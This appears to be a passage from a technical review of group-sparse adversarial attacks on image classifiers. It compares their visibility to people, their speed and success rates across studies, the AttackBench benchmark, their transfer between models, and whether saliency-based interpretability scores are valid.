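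In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the measures directly. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat and let them strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it. The analysis used 42 participants who passed attention checks. On the cat, changes to 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered across the image, and at 37 when they were around the eyes.

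At equal strength, these two perturbations have the same number of changed pixels, the same largest change, and the same ℓp norm for every p, including the Euclidean norm, so none of these measures can predict which one people will notice first. This matters especially for group-sparse attacks, which may well concentrate their changes on the parts of an object that people look at.

Both the number of changes and their strength affected visibility. Participants noticed a rectangle of 96 pixels on the cat at a median of 35 steps and a square of 10,201 pixels at a median of 12. When only one red value in the picture changed, many participants gave up looking for it, even at 128 steps. Very sparse attacks can therefore go unnoticed even when their largest change is big. Of the measures that Sen and colleagues compared, the ℓ3 norm fitted best, but only approximately. Participants could switch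 back to the original image, which made the changes easier to find than for someone who sees only the altered version.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on vision-language models, all capped at 16 steps, and found large differences in how altered their images looked. Ten participants each saw 40 images from these attacks and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the percentages only rank the attacks and don't show how many changes people would spot unprompted.

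Computed measures of visual similarity are an easier substitute for tests with people. Shirian and colleagues used LPIPS and DISTS, which compare images through the features that a neural network extracts from them. For ℓ1-APGD on the ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 reduced the median LPIPS distance by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. They warn that these reductions are not evidence about human vision. Sen and colleagues' results support this warning, because a distance based on a network's internal features also failed to match their participants' judgements.

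Croce and Hein claim, based on example images, that their locally limited changes are almost invisible. In one image, changes to 0.04% of the pixels are plainly visible when there is no cap on their size. Changes to 2.7% of the pixels are visible with a single cap for the whole image, but Croce and Hein judged them not to be visible with the local limits.

*SCOOTER* (2025) describes a more careful procedure. Each participant rates 106 images, some real and some altered, on a five-point scale of how sure they are that the image was modified. Six of the items are attention checks, and the analysis excludes anyone who fails two. The procedure is meant for attacks with no limit on the size of the change, but it could also test whether people notice GSE's compact patches sooner than SAPF's fainter, more scattered changes.

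## Why published comparisons of speed and success disagree

Published times for the same attack can differ by a factor of more than 800. The table gives seconds per image for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The homotopy attack's time of 23 seconds is for the version that counts elements, and its other two times are for the group version.

| Attack | Zhu and colleagues | Sadiku and colleagues, one image at a time | Sadiku and colleagues, batches of 100 | Heshmati and colleagues |
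|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrAttack | 143 | – | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| SAPF | 100 | 277 | – | – |
| Homotopy attack | 23 | 754 | – | 581 |
| Frank-Wolfe attack | – | – | 0.32 | 0.053 |
| GSE | – | 4.08 | 0.16 | 1.76 |

Even the ranking of attacks by speed differs between papers. Sadiku and colleagues found GSE eight times as fast as StrAttack, but Heshmati and colleagues found StrAttack about ten times as fast as GSE. On ImageNet, however, both groups found GSE the fastest of the three attacks they had both timed.

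### Batches, searches and hardware

A graphics card can do thousands of calculations at once, and a single 32 × 32 image uses only a small part of its capacity. In untargeted attacks by Sadiku and colleagues, GSE took 2.93 seconds per image when run on one image at a time and 0.13 seconds per image in batches of 100. A batch therefore took 13 seconds, only about 4.4 times as long as a single image. The gain should be smaller for large networks, because one image already uses more of the card's capacity.

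Repeated searches also add time. Zhu and colleagues say StrAttack and SAPF are slow because the whole algorithm has to be rerun with different penalty weights. Sadiku and colleagues ran every attack for 200 iterations.

These two causes could account for most of the fall in StrAttack's time from 143 seconds to 1.28, a factor of 111. Batching made GSE's targeted attacks about 25 times faster. If Zhu and colleagues attacked one image at a time, and batching speeds up StrAttack as much as GSE, then the searches, iteration limit, classifier and hardware together account for the remaining factor of only 4.4. Faster hardware is unlikely to be the main cause, because SAPF took almost three times as long in the later paper as in the earlier one.

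StrAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack ran six to eight times faster for Heshmati and colleagues than in Sadiku and colleagues' batches, but GSE ran 11 times slower. A better graphics card or a smaller network would not explain GSE's slowdown, because it would have sped up all three attacks. Smaller batches for GSE or a longer search for λ could explain it.

### What one iteration costs

Most iterations need one forward pass to compute the model's output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. If the attack needs the gradient only for the image, the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Soft, half or hard thresholding adds a few operations per element, which is negligible beside the millions of multiplications in even a small network.

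Overlapping groups can make an attack much slower. ATOS runs 2,000 iterations in both its pixel version and its group version, but on the small CIFAR-10 network the untargeted pixel attack took 0.032 seconds and the group attack took 0.292. The overlapping groups seem to account for about nine tenths of the group attack's time. On the much larger ResNet152, the times were 5.53 and 6.14 seconds, so the groups added about 11%.

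Iterations of different attacks can also involve very different amounts of computation. In untargeted attacks, the group version of the homotopy attack took 499 seconds per image and GSE took 2.93. If both figures cover 200 iterations, each homotopy iteration took 170 times as long. One round of the homotopy attack includes many steps of nmAPG, which uses an extra forward pass for every step size it tries. Suppose each nmAPG step computes one gradient at the extrapolated point and another for the monitor step, and tries three step sizes for each. It then uses two forward and two backward passes for the gradients and six forward passes for the trials, or ten passes in all.

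Searches and restarts multiply the total:

passes = restarts × values of λ × iterations × passes per iteration

One GSE run of 200 iterations needs about 400 passes, and trying nine values of λ would raise this to 3,600. PDPGD with 100 restarts of 500 iterations, followed by 500 more iterations for refinement, needs about 101,000 passes.

Passes are a fairer unit than seconds because they don't depend on the hardware or the batch size. In *AttackBench*, σ-zero used almost the same number of passes on two CIFAR-10 networks, but its recorded run times were 4.3 and 292 seconds. Counting passes also allows a fair comparison with attacks that use no gradients. Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 iterations for every 1,000 they gave σ-zero, because Sparse-RS makes only forward passes.

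The unit still excludes any work done outside the network, including most of the time that ATOS spends on its windows on CIFAR-10 and the singular value computations in the Frank-Wolfe attack.

### Conflicting success rates

The group version of the homotopy attack succeeded every time in the original paper by Zhu and colleagues and on the 100 images that Sadiku and colleagues tried. Heshmati and colleagues, however, report success rates of 63% for untargeted attacks and 51% for attacks on the least likely label. Chance can't explain the gap, because an attack with a true success rate of 63% would practically never succeed 100 times in a row. The classifier is not an obvious cause either, since Zhu and colleagues and Heshmati and colleagues both used small convolutional networks with about 80% accuracy.

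A lower cap on the changes might explain the untargeted result. The average peak change was 0.029 in that test and 0.047 in the targeted attacks by Zhu and colleagues. But in the test with the least likely label, the average peak was 0.069, so the cap there must have been higher than the original 0.05, and the attack still failed on half the images.

The published algorithm keeps lowering λ until the attack works, so a low success rate suggests that the runs ended early or that the settings let the attack stall. The attack took 199 to 581 seconds per image, which was a good reason to stop early. Both later papers left it out of their ImageNet tests, partly because it was so slow.

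How a study handles failed attacks can greatly affect the success rate it reports, as results for the Frank-Wolfe attack show. Sadiku and colleagues fixed the attack's budget at 5, and on an ImageNet ResNet50 it never succeeded for the hardest of ten random labels. Heshmati and colleagues relaxed an attack's settings when it failed, and they report a 45% success rate for the least likely label on a ResNet152. Relaxed settings can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 Heshmati and colleagues report a lower rate than Sadiku and colleagues (14.4% against 40.5%).

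The two papers also define the "worst case" differently. Sadiku and colleagues use the label on which the attack does worst, which they can identify only after trying several. Heshmati and colleagues use the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which may not be the hardest to reach.

### How failures can improve an average

Averaging over successful attacks rewards an attack for failing on hard images. Suppose two attacks each face eight easy images and two hard ones, and the table gives the number of pixels they change:

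| | Each easy image | Each hard image | Average over successes | Median, counting failures as infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20 | 200 | 56 | 20 |
| Attack B | 30 | fails | 30 | 30 |

Attack A is better on every image, but its average is almost twice as high. Cinà and colleagues avoid this by counting a failure as infinitely many changes and reporting the median. But the median doesn't measure how many changes the harder half of the images need, so it would still be 20 if attack A needed 2,000 pixels for each hard image.

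In Sadiku and colleagues' tests on the vision transformer, the Frank-Wolfe attack changed an average of 6,002 pixels in targeted attacks, which succeeded 11.2% of the time, and 7,515 in untargeted attacks, which succeeded 57.9% of the time. Producing one particular wrong label can't be easier than producing any wrong label, so the targeted average is probably lower because it leaves out the harder cases, where the attack failed.

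Which attack ranks first can also depend on whether a comparison counts changed elements or changed pixels. In the untargeted ResNet152 test by Heshmati and colleagues, Croce and Hein's projected-gradient attack changed fewer pixels than the gradual sparse attack but more than twice as many elements (1,179 against 548).

Tuning also favours whoever runs the test. Heshmati and colleagues searched for good settings for every attack, but ATOS's own settings also vary with the network and the task. The time per image doesn't include the time spent on this search, which anyone attacking a new kind of model would have to repeat.

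### AttackBench as a common test

*AttackBench* tests each attack on the same models and allows at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can finish running but can't improve. The benchmark uses the best perturbation the attack found, while many published programs return the last one.

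All the attacks are untargeted and use their default settings. Attacks with a fixed budget need an extra search to find the smallest budget that works. When the budget is a number of changes, the search starts at 100, doubles or halves the budget until it has an upper and a lower limit, and then narrows the interval. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 iterations.

Nobody knows the true minimum for each image, so the benchmark takes the smallest successful perturbation from any of the tested attacks as its reference. It then plots the model's accuracy against the number of permitted changes. Its score, called optimality, is

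(ρk₀ − A) / (ρk₀ − A*)

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, k₀ is the smallest number of changes at which the reference fools the model on every image, and A and A* are the areas up to k₀ under the curves of the attack and the reference.

Suppose the model labels four images correctly, and the reference needs 2, 4, 6 and 8 changes. Then k₀ is 8. The area under a curve is the average number of changes needed, with failures and anything above 8 counted as 8. This average is 5 for the reference and 5.75 for an attack that needs 2, 5 and 8 changes and fails on the last image. The attack's score is (8 − 5.75)/(8 − 5) = 75%.

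A single hard image can raise the scores a lot. An attack that needs twice as many changes as the reference on each of the four images scores 33%. If both need 100 changes on a fifth image, k₀ becomes 100 and the score rises to 95%.

For attacks that minimise the number of changed elements, the CIFAR-10 averages over five networks were:

| Attack | Success rate | Optimality | Passes used |
|---|---|---|---|
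| σ-zero | 100% | 98.4% | 1,998 |
| FMN | 98.7% | 85.3% | 2,000 |
| VFGA | 94.4% | 80.2% | 406 |
| Croce and Hein's projected-gradient attack | 100% | 66.7% | 1,820 |
| PDPGD | 99.5% | 39.3% | 1,826 |

VFGA is a randomised attack that saves passes by stopping early. On ImageNet, σ-zero scored 99.8%, while VFGA succeeded on only 63.6% of images.

σ-zero is clearly the best of these five under this budget, but the reference for the count comes from the same five attacks. A score near 100% therefore means that σ-zero usually found the best perturbation in this group, which may still be far from the true minimum. Sparse-RS, GreedyFool and the homotopy attack are not in the comparison.

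PDPGD came last in the benchmark despite its strong results in 2021. Those earlier results used up to 50 times as many passes, and Matyasko and Chau counted pixels, while the benchmark counts elements. Counting elements may also put Croce and Hein's attack at a disadvantage, because it selects whole pixels.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists PDPGD among the few attacks that consistently beat the others. That is true for the ℓ1 norm, where PDPGD ranks first on CIFAR-10, but not for ℓ0, the number of changed input values.

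Results also depend on the network attacked. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein's attack scored 91.0% and FMN scored 92.8%. On another, the scores were 42.6% and 83.4%. A paper that tested only one of these networks could report a near tie or a clear win for FMN, depending on which it used.

Different implementations of the same attack can also give very different results. On CIFAR-10, the original code for ℓ1-APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a popular library, scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. Comparisons of group attacks could have the same problem, since Sadiku and colleagues adapted StrAttack's code to another software framework and wrote their own version of the Frank-Wolfe attack.

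*AttackBench*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, promised a continuously updated ranking. Its project page gives the same totals as the paper, 20 attacks and 102 implementations. None of the attacks listed in the paper is a group attack. Ranking GSE or ATOS by the number of changed elements would be unfair, because they change more elements in order to change fewer regions. A fair test would have to count groups, such as touched windows of a fixed size, and include targeted attacks.

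### Models the attacker did not use

An attack computed on one model may also fool another, in which case the attacker doesn't need access to the second model's gradients. Sadiku and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on three ImageNet models: ResNet50, the older convolutional network VGG19 and the transformer Swin-V2-B. The table gives the success rates on each model for attacks computed on the other two.

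| Model tested | GSE | StrAttack | Frank-Wolfe attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.0–8.6% | 5.0–8.7% | 9.6–10.2% |
| Swin-V2-B | 4.3–5.2% | 4.1–5.3% | 5.3–6.1% |
| VGG19 | 15.4–18.3% | 18.1–19.9% | 19.3–20.0% |

GSE's perturbations almost always fooled the model they were computed on but rarely fooled other models. The success rates depend more on the model tested than on the attack. All three attacks succeeded most often on VGG19, perhaps because any change to the input easily disturbs it. Testing random changes of the same size would show how much the attacks themselves contribute.

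Attacks that make the smallest possible change should transfer poorly to other models. Suppose two models each classify an input correctly with a margin of 2. Changing the first element of the input by one unit lowers the margin by 4 on the first model and by 3 on the second. Changing the second element by one unit lowers it by 3 on the first model and by 4 on the second. The smallest one-element attack on the first model changes the first element by 0.5. This lowers the second model's margin by only 1.5, so the second model still classifies the input correctly. Changing the same element by 0.67 would fool both models. The Frank-Wolfe attack, which usually changes far more pixels than GSE, had the highest transfer rate for five of the six pairs of models, although it often failed on the model it was computed on.

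*Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tries to improve transfer by training a generator, a network that takes an image and returns a perturbation. One part of the generator produces the size of each change and another produces a mask of pixels. Training is slow, but the generator can then attack each new image without a new optimisation. Comparing times per image would therefore favour the generator unless training time was included.

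During training, the method chooses groups as follows:

1. Divide the image into separate squares, of 13 × 13 pixels for Inception-v3 or 8 × 8 for ResNet50.
2. Compute a class activation map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the model's answer.
3. Score each square by the Euclidean size of the map's values inside it, and keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring squares.
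4. Round the generator's mask to zeros and ones, with zeros outside the chosen squares.

The "exact" group sparsity in the title refers to the fixed number in step 3. Ming and colleagues found that a setting of 0.6 worked best, which appears to mean keeping 60% of the squares. If so, the group limit removes only the least relevant parts of the image, and a separate penalty on the mask has to make the attack sparse.

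Rounding blocks the gradient, so at each training step the method leaves a random share of the mask unrounded. An extra loss term pulls the unrounded values towards the rounded ones. The mask penalty starts only in a second stage of training, because a strong penalty from the beginning made the perturbation disappear.

Ming and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet images, with changes of at most 10 steps out of 255. They report better average transfer than four earlier sparse attacks at about the same sparsity, with a clear gain when they trained the generator on ResNet50. But TSAA, an earlier generator with no group constraint, did better on DenseNet161, so the group constraint doesn't help on every model. These results can't be compared directly with GSE's 4% to 18%, because this generator only has to cause some wrong label, while GSE's attacks aimed at a particular one.

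## Whether the changed regions explain the model's decision

When StrAttack makes a network label an ostrich as a unicycle, the changed region looks roughly like a unicycle's frame. When it makes a network read a handwritten 4 as a 3, it mostly changes pixels that belong to the shape of a 3. Xu and colleagues take such examples as evidence that grouped attacks are easier to interpret than scattered ones. Sadiku and colleagues put "explainable" in the full name of GSE, and Heshmati and colleagues say ATOS highlights the regions that are critical to the network. All three teams claim that grouped changes fall on the parts of an image that matter to the model, and so reveal what it relies on.

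### The saliency map and the interpretability score

All three papers test this claim with an adversarial saliency map, which estimates how useful it would be to brighten each element. The map uses the network's raw scores for the labels (logits), before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If brightening an element raises the target label's score and lowers the true label's score, then

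saliency = (slope of the target's score) × |slope of the true label's score|

Otherwise the saliency is zero. The interpretability score then measures how much of the perturbation lies on elements whose saliency exceeds a threshold, usually a percentile of the map:

score = ‖part of δ on the high-saliency elements‖ / ‖δ‖

Here is an example with four elements:

| Element | Slope of target's score | Slope of true label's score | Saliency | Change |
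|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The median saliency is 0.5, so a threshold at the 50th percentile selects elements 1 and 2. The perturbation has Euclidean size 0.5 overall and 0.3 on those two elements, which gives a score of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Squared sizes add across elements, so 0.6² = 36% of the squared size lies on high-saliency elements.

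The map leaves out elements that the attack should darken. For example, it leaves out element 3, even though darkening that element by 0.4 moves the two labels' scores 1.6 closer together, slightly more than the 1.5 from element 1.

Sadiku and colleagues print a different condition, under which an element needs only one of the two slopes to have the right sign. Element 4 would then have a saliency of 2, higher than element 2's, although brightening element 4 helps the true label more than the target. The printed condition may be a misprint. If their code follows it, their scores aren't comparable with those of Xu and colleagues.

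### Class activation maps

A class activation map shows which areas of an image contribute to the score of one label. It applies to convolutional networks that average each unit of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then compute each label's score as a weighted sum of these averages. The map's value at each position is the same weighted sum, applied to the activations at that position. If a label gives two units the weights 2 and −1, a position where their activations are 3 and 1 has the value 5, and a position where they are 1 and 2 has the value 0.

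The map is coarse because a ResNet50 reduces a 299 × 299 image to a grid of about 10 × 10 positions, and software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. The map can show that the dog's head matters, but not which of its pixels do.

Xu et al. use this map in place of the saliency map when computing the interpretability score. Sadiku et al. and Zhu et al. instead show the maps next to the perturbations so that readers can compare them by eye.

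### What the papers measured

With the class activation map, StrAttack's average score on 500 ImageNet examples was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With the saliency map, StrAttack also scored higher, but Xu and colleagues concede that the improvement does not seem significant. They argue that StrAttack achieves the improvement while changing far fewer pixels.

Sadiku and colleagues compared targeted attacks on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with thresholds from the 50th to the 90th percentile. GSE scored highest, especially at high thresholds. The other group attacks, StrAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack, scored above PGD0 and Sparse-RS, which choose pixels without grouping them.

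Heshmati and colleagues found that ATOS scored higher than StrAttack and about the same as the homotopy attack. They used the versions that limit the peak change and aimed for the least likely label. They did not test GSE, so it is unknown whether GSE or ATOS would score higher.

None of these papers gives the score a perturbation would get by chance. If the high-saliency elements make up a tenth of the image, a perturbation spread over many elements without regard to the map would have about a tenth of its squared size on them, and would score about √0.1, or 0.32. A lower threshold selects more elements, so the chance score is higher. For the class activation map, a perturbation would score 0.65 by chance if the selected area covered 42% of the image.

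The score expected by chance also depends on sparsity. If a tenth of the elements are selected, a perturbation that makes ten equal changes at random positions scores 0.25 on average, and one that makes a single change scores 0.10. Attacks that change very few pixels are therefore at a disadvantage, which may partly explain why PGD0 and Sparse-RS scored low. This disadvantage can't explain GSE's lead over StrAttack and the Frank-Wolfe attack, since both usually change more pixels than GSE.

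### Shared gradients

A high score is weak evidence because the attack and the saliency map both use the same gradients. In the example, an attack that widens the gap between the target's score and the true label's score uses the difference between the slopes of those two scores, while the map multiplies the slopes. Both methods rank element 1 first, so some of their agreement comes from the shared gradients.

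Researchers used the saliency map to design attacks before they used it to evaluate them. Heshmati and colleagues note that the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an early sparse attack, uses the map to pick which elements to change. Such an attack would naturally score high on a test based on the same map. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, would be expected to score low even if the pixels it changed mattered just as much to the model.

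The agreement isn't complete, because the map describes only the original image, while an attack recomputes its gradients as the image changes. Grouping can also force an attack to skip elements with large gradients. GSE's lead over other gradient-based attacks therefore reflects a real difference, but only in how closely the attacks follow the initial gradients.

An attack can follow the gradients without finding the reasons for a decision. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 3h + 2b − 5c and its score for "cat" is 5c, where h is 1 if the picture shows a dog's head, b is 1 if it shows a dog's body, and c is the brightness of one corner pixel. For a picture with a head, a body and a black corner, the "dog" score is 5 and the "cat" score is 0, entirely because of the head and body. The easiest attack brightens the corner to just over 0.5. The corner is also the only place with positive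 saliency, so the attack gets a perfect score of 1, although the corner contributed nothing to the original decision. The attack reveals a weakness in the network, which is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the picture as a dog.

The saliency map can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every label's raw score changes the gradients of those scores but not the probabilities. In the four-element example, adding four times the brightness of element 1 to every score would change the slopes for element 1 to 6 and 1, and its saliency would fall from 6 to 0. An attack based on the probabilities or on the gap between the two scores would make the same changes to the input, but its interpretability score would drop from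 0.6 to 0.

Class activation maps have the same weakness, because adding the same amount to a unit's weight for every label changes the maps but not the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that its raw scores depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, while its final outputs stay the same. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case. A map based on differences between the labels' scores would avoid the problem.

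### Sanity checks for saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether common saliency maps depend on the model at all. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. Another compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

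Randomising the network's weights barely changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Guided GradCAM, which builds on Guided Backpropagation, also failed this test. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM, a gradient-based variant of the class activation map, passed.

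The maps used for the attacks are closer to the methods that passed, so these results don't discredit them. The results are, however, evidence against judging maps by eye. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, some methods still produced maps with a visible outline of a bird, although the signs of the maps' values no longer matched the original. A perturbation that covers the bird in a picture may look equally convincing for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

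Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test results depend partly on the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it, and ImageNet pictures often have a single object in the centre. They built tasks in which the correct region was known and differed from what an untrained network would highlight. On these tasks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. They conclude that the sanity check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, so passing it is only weak evidence that a map is good.

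Their objection also applies to the attacks. If most objects are near the centre, any compact change there will tend to overlap both the object and its class activation map. A fair comparison would include a random patch of the same size and shape, placed near the centre.

### The killer whale and the trainer

Zhu and colleagues show six images attacked by the group version of the homotopy attack. In five of them, the changes cover the areas that the class activation map marks as most important for the true label. In the sixth, which shows a killer whale with its trainer, the changes are on the trainer.

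Zhu and colleagues suggest that whales and trainers often appeared together in the training images, so the network learned to treat a trainer as a sign of a killer whale. The class activation map for "killer whale" also highlights the trainer, which supports this reading. If this reading is right, the attack has exposed a spurious cue, as an explanation should.

The attack's target label was "face powder", and a person is an obvious place to create evidence for that label, whether or not the network relies on the trainer to recognise the whale. One could test this by painting over the trainer and checking whether the score for "killer whale" falls, or by repeating the attack with a target unrelated to people, but Zhu and colleagues report neither test.

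The example also shows that the claim is hard to falsify, because changes on the object count as evidence that the attack is explainable, while changes elsewhere count as a discovery about the network. Similarly, when ATOS's changes lie only partly on the object, Heshmati and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks lack interpretability.

The choice of penalty also affects which regions change. Zhu and colleagues found that the version of their attack that counts individual elements sometimes changes pixels away from the object, because those pixels help the attack more. The group version usually covers the object, because it selects the groups with the largest combined effect. The same network can therefore seem to rely on different parts of an image, depending on which penalty the attack uses.

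### Counterfactual explanations from robust models

The case for ATOS is stronger on adversarially trained models. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For a correctly labelled picture of a slug, it might be a similar picture with a shell added, which the model labels "snail". *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) notes that such an explanation, unlike a saliency map, is tied directly to the model's decision. The changed image does get the new label, so nobody has to assume that a steep gradient means importance.

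Any successful attack changes the model's decision, so a useful counterfactual must also show recognisable features of the new class. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) explains that attacks on ordinary classifiers produce noise that people can't see, while attacks on robust models produce meaningful changes. It also lists sparsity and closeness to the original image among the requirements for a good counterfactual, and both are aims of a group-sparse attack.

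Heshmati and colleagues attacked two of the most robust ImageNet models on a public leaderboard, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L transformer. They report that ATOS replaced key regions of the original object with features of the new class. In untargeted attacks, the new label tended to be closely related to the original, and both models relabelled one image as "snail" although ATOS had changed it differently for each. Every attack tested made visible changes. Heshmati and colleagues describe the Frank-Wolfe attack's changes as noise and StrAttack's as sometimes meaningless, and found GSE's more meaningful than StrAttack's.

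The published evidence is eight images altered by ATOS, made from two randomly chosen photographs using two models and two kinds of attack. Heshmati and colleagues judged the images by eye and report no ratings by other people. They also cite ATOS's interpretability scores and GSE's failures in support of their argument, but those results come from ordinary networks.

ATOS was also not the first method of this kind, although Heshmati and colleagues say earlier frameworks did not offer such explanations. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues had already used a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to produce sparse counterfactuals from robust models in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022). They also used these counterfactuals to find spurious features that ImageNet classifiers had learned, which is a more useful demonstration than showing that a perturbation resembles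 its target.

Even a convincing counterfactual doesn't show which features led to the original prediction. If adding a shell to an image of a slug changes the model's prediction to "snail", this shows only that the model associates shells with snails.

### What a controlled test would need

A better test would use images in which the experimenter knows where the evidence is. In one of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, each picture combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The correct label always comes from the same group of five classes, which includes espresso but not baboon, so the baboon photograph is irrelevant. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses a similar design, BlockMNIST, in which the position of the informative part also varies.

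One could run GSE, ATOS and an ungrouped attack on such a network and measure how much of each perturbation falls on the espresso. About half would fall there by chance. An attack might instead succeed by drawing features of a banana, another class in the first group, over the baboon. The changed region would then have had no bearing on the original label, which would be direct evidence against reading it as the reason for the decision.

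The test would also need some comparisons:

- **Random patches** of the same size and shape, to find out what compactness alone achieves.
- **Networks with random weights or shuffled training labels**, to check that the chosen regions depend on what the network has learned.
- **Covering the chosen region in the original image**, to see whether the score for the original label falls more than when one covers another region of the same size.

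For counterfactuals, people who don't know the target label could look at a few hundred altered images from robust models and name the new class. They should also see images from Boreiko and colleagues' method and from an ungrouped attack, because robust models may produce recognisable features even when the attack doesn't group its changes.
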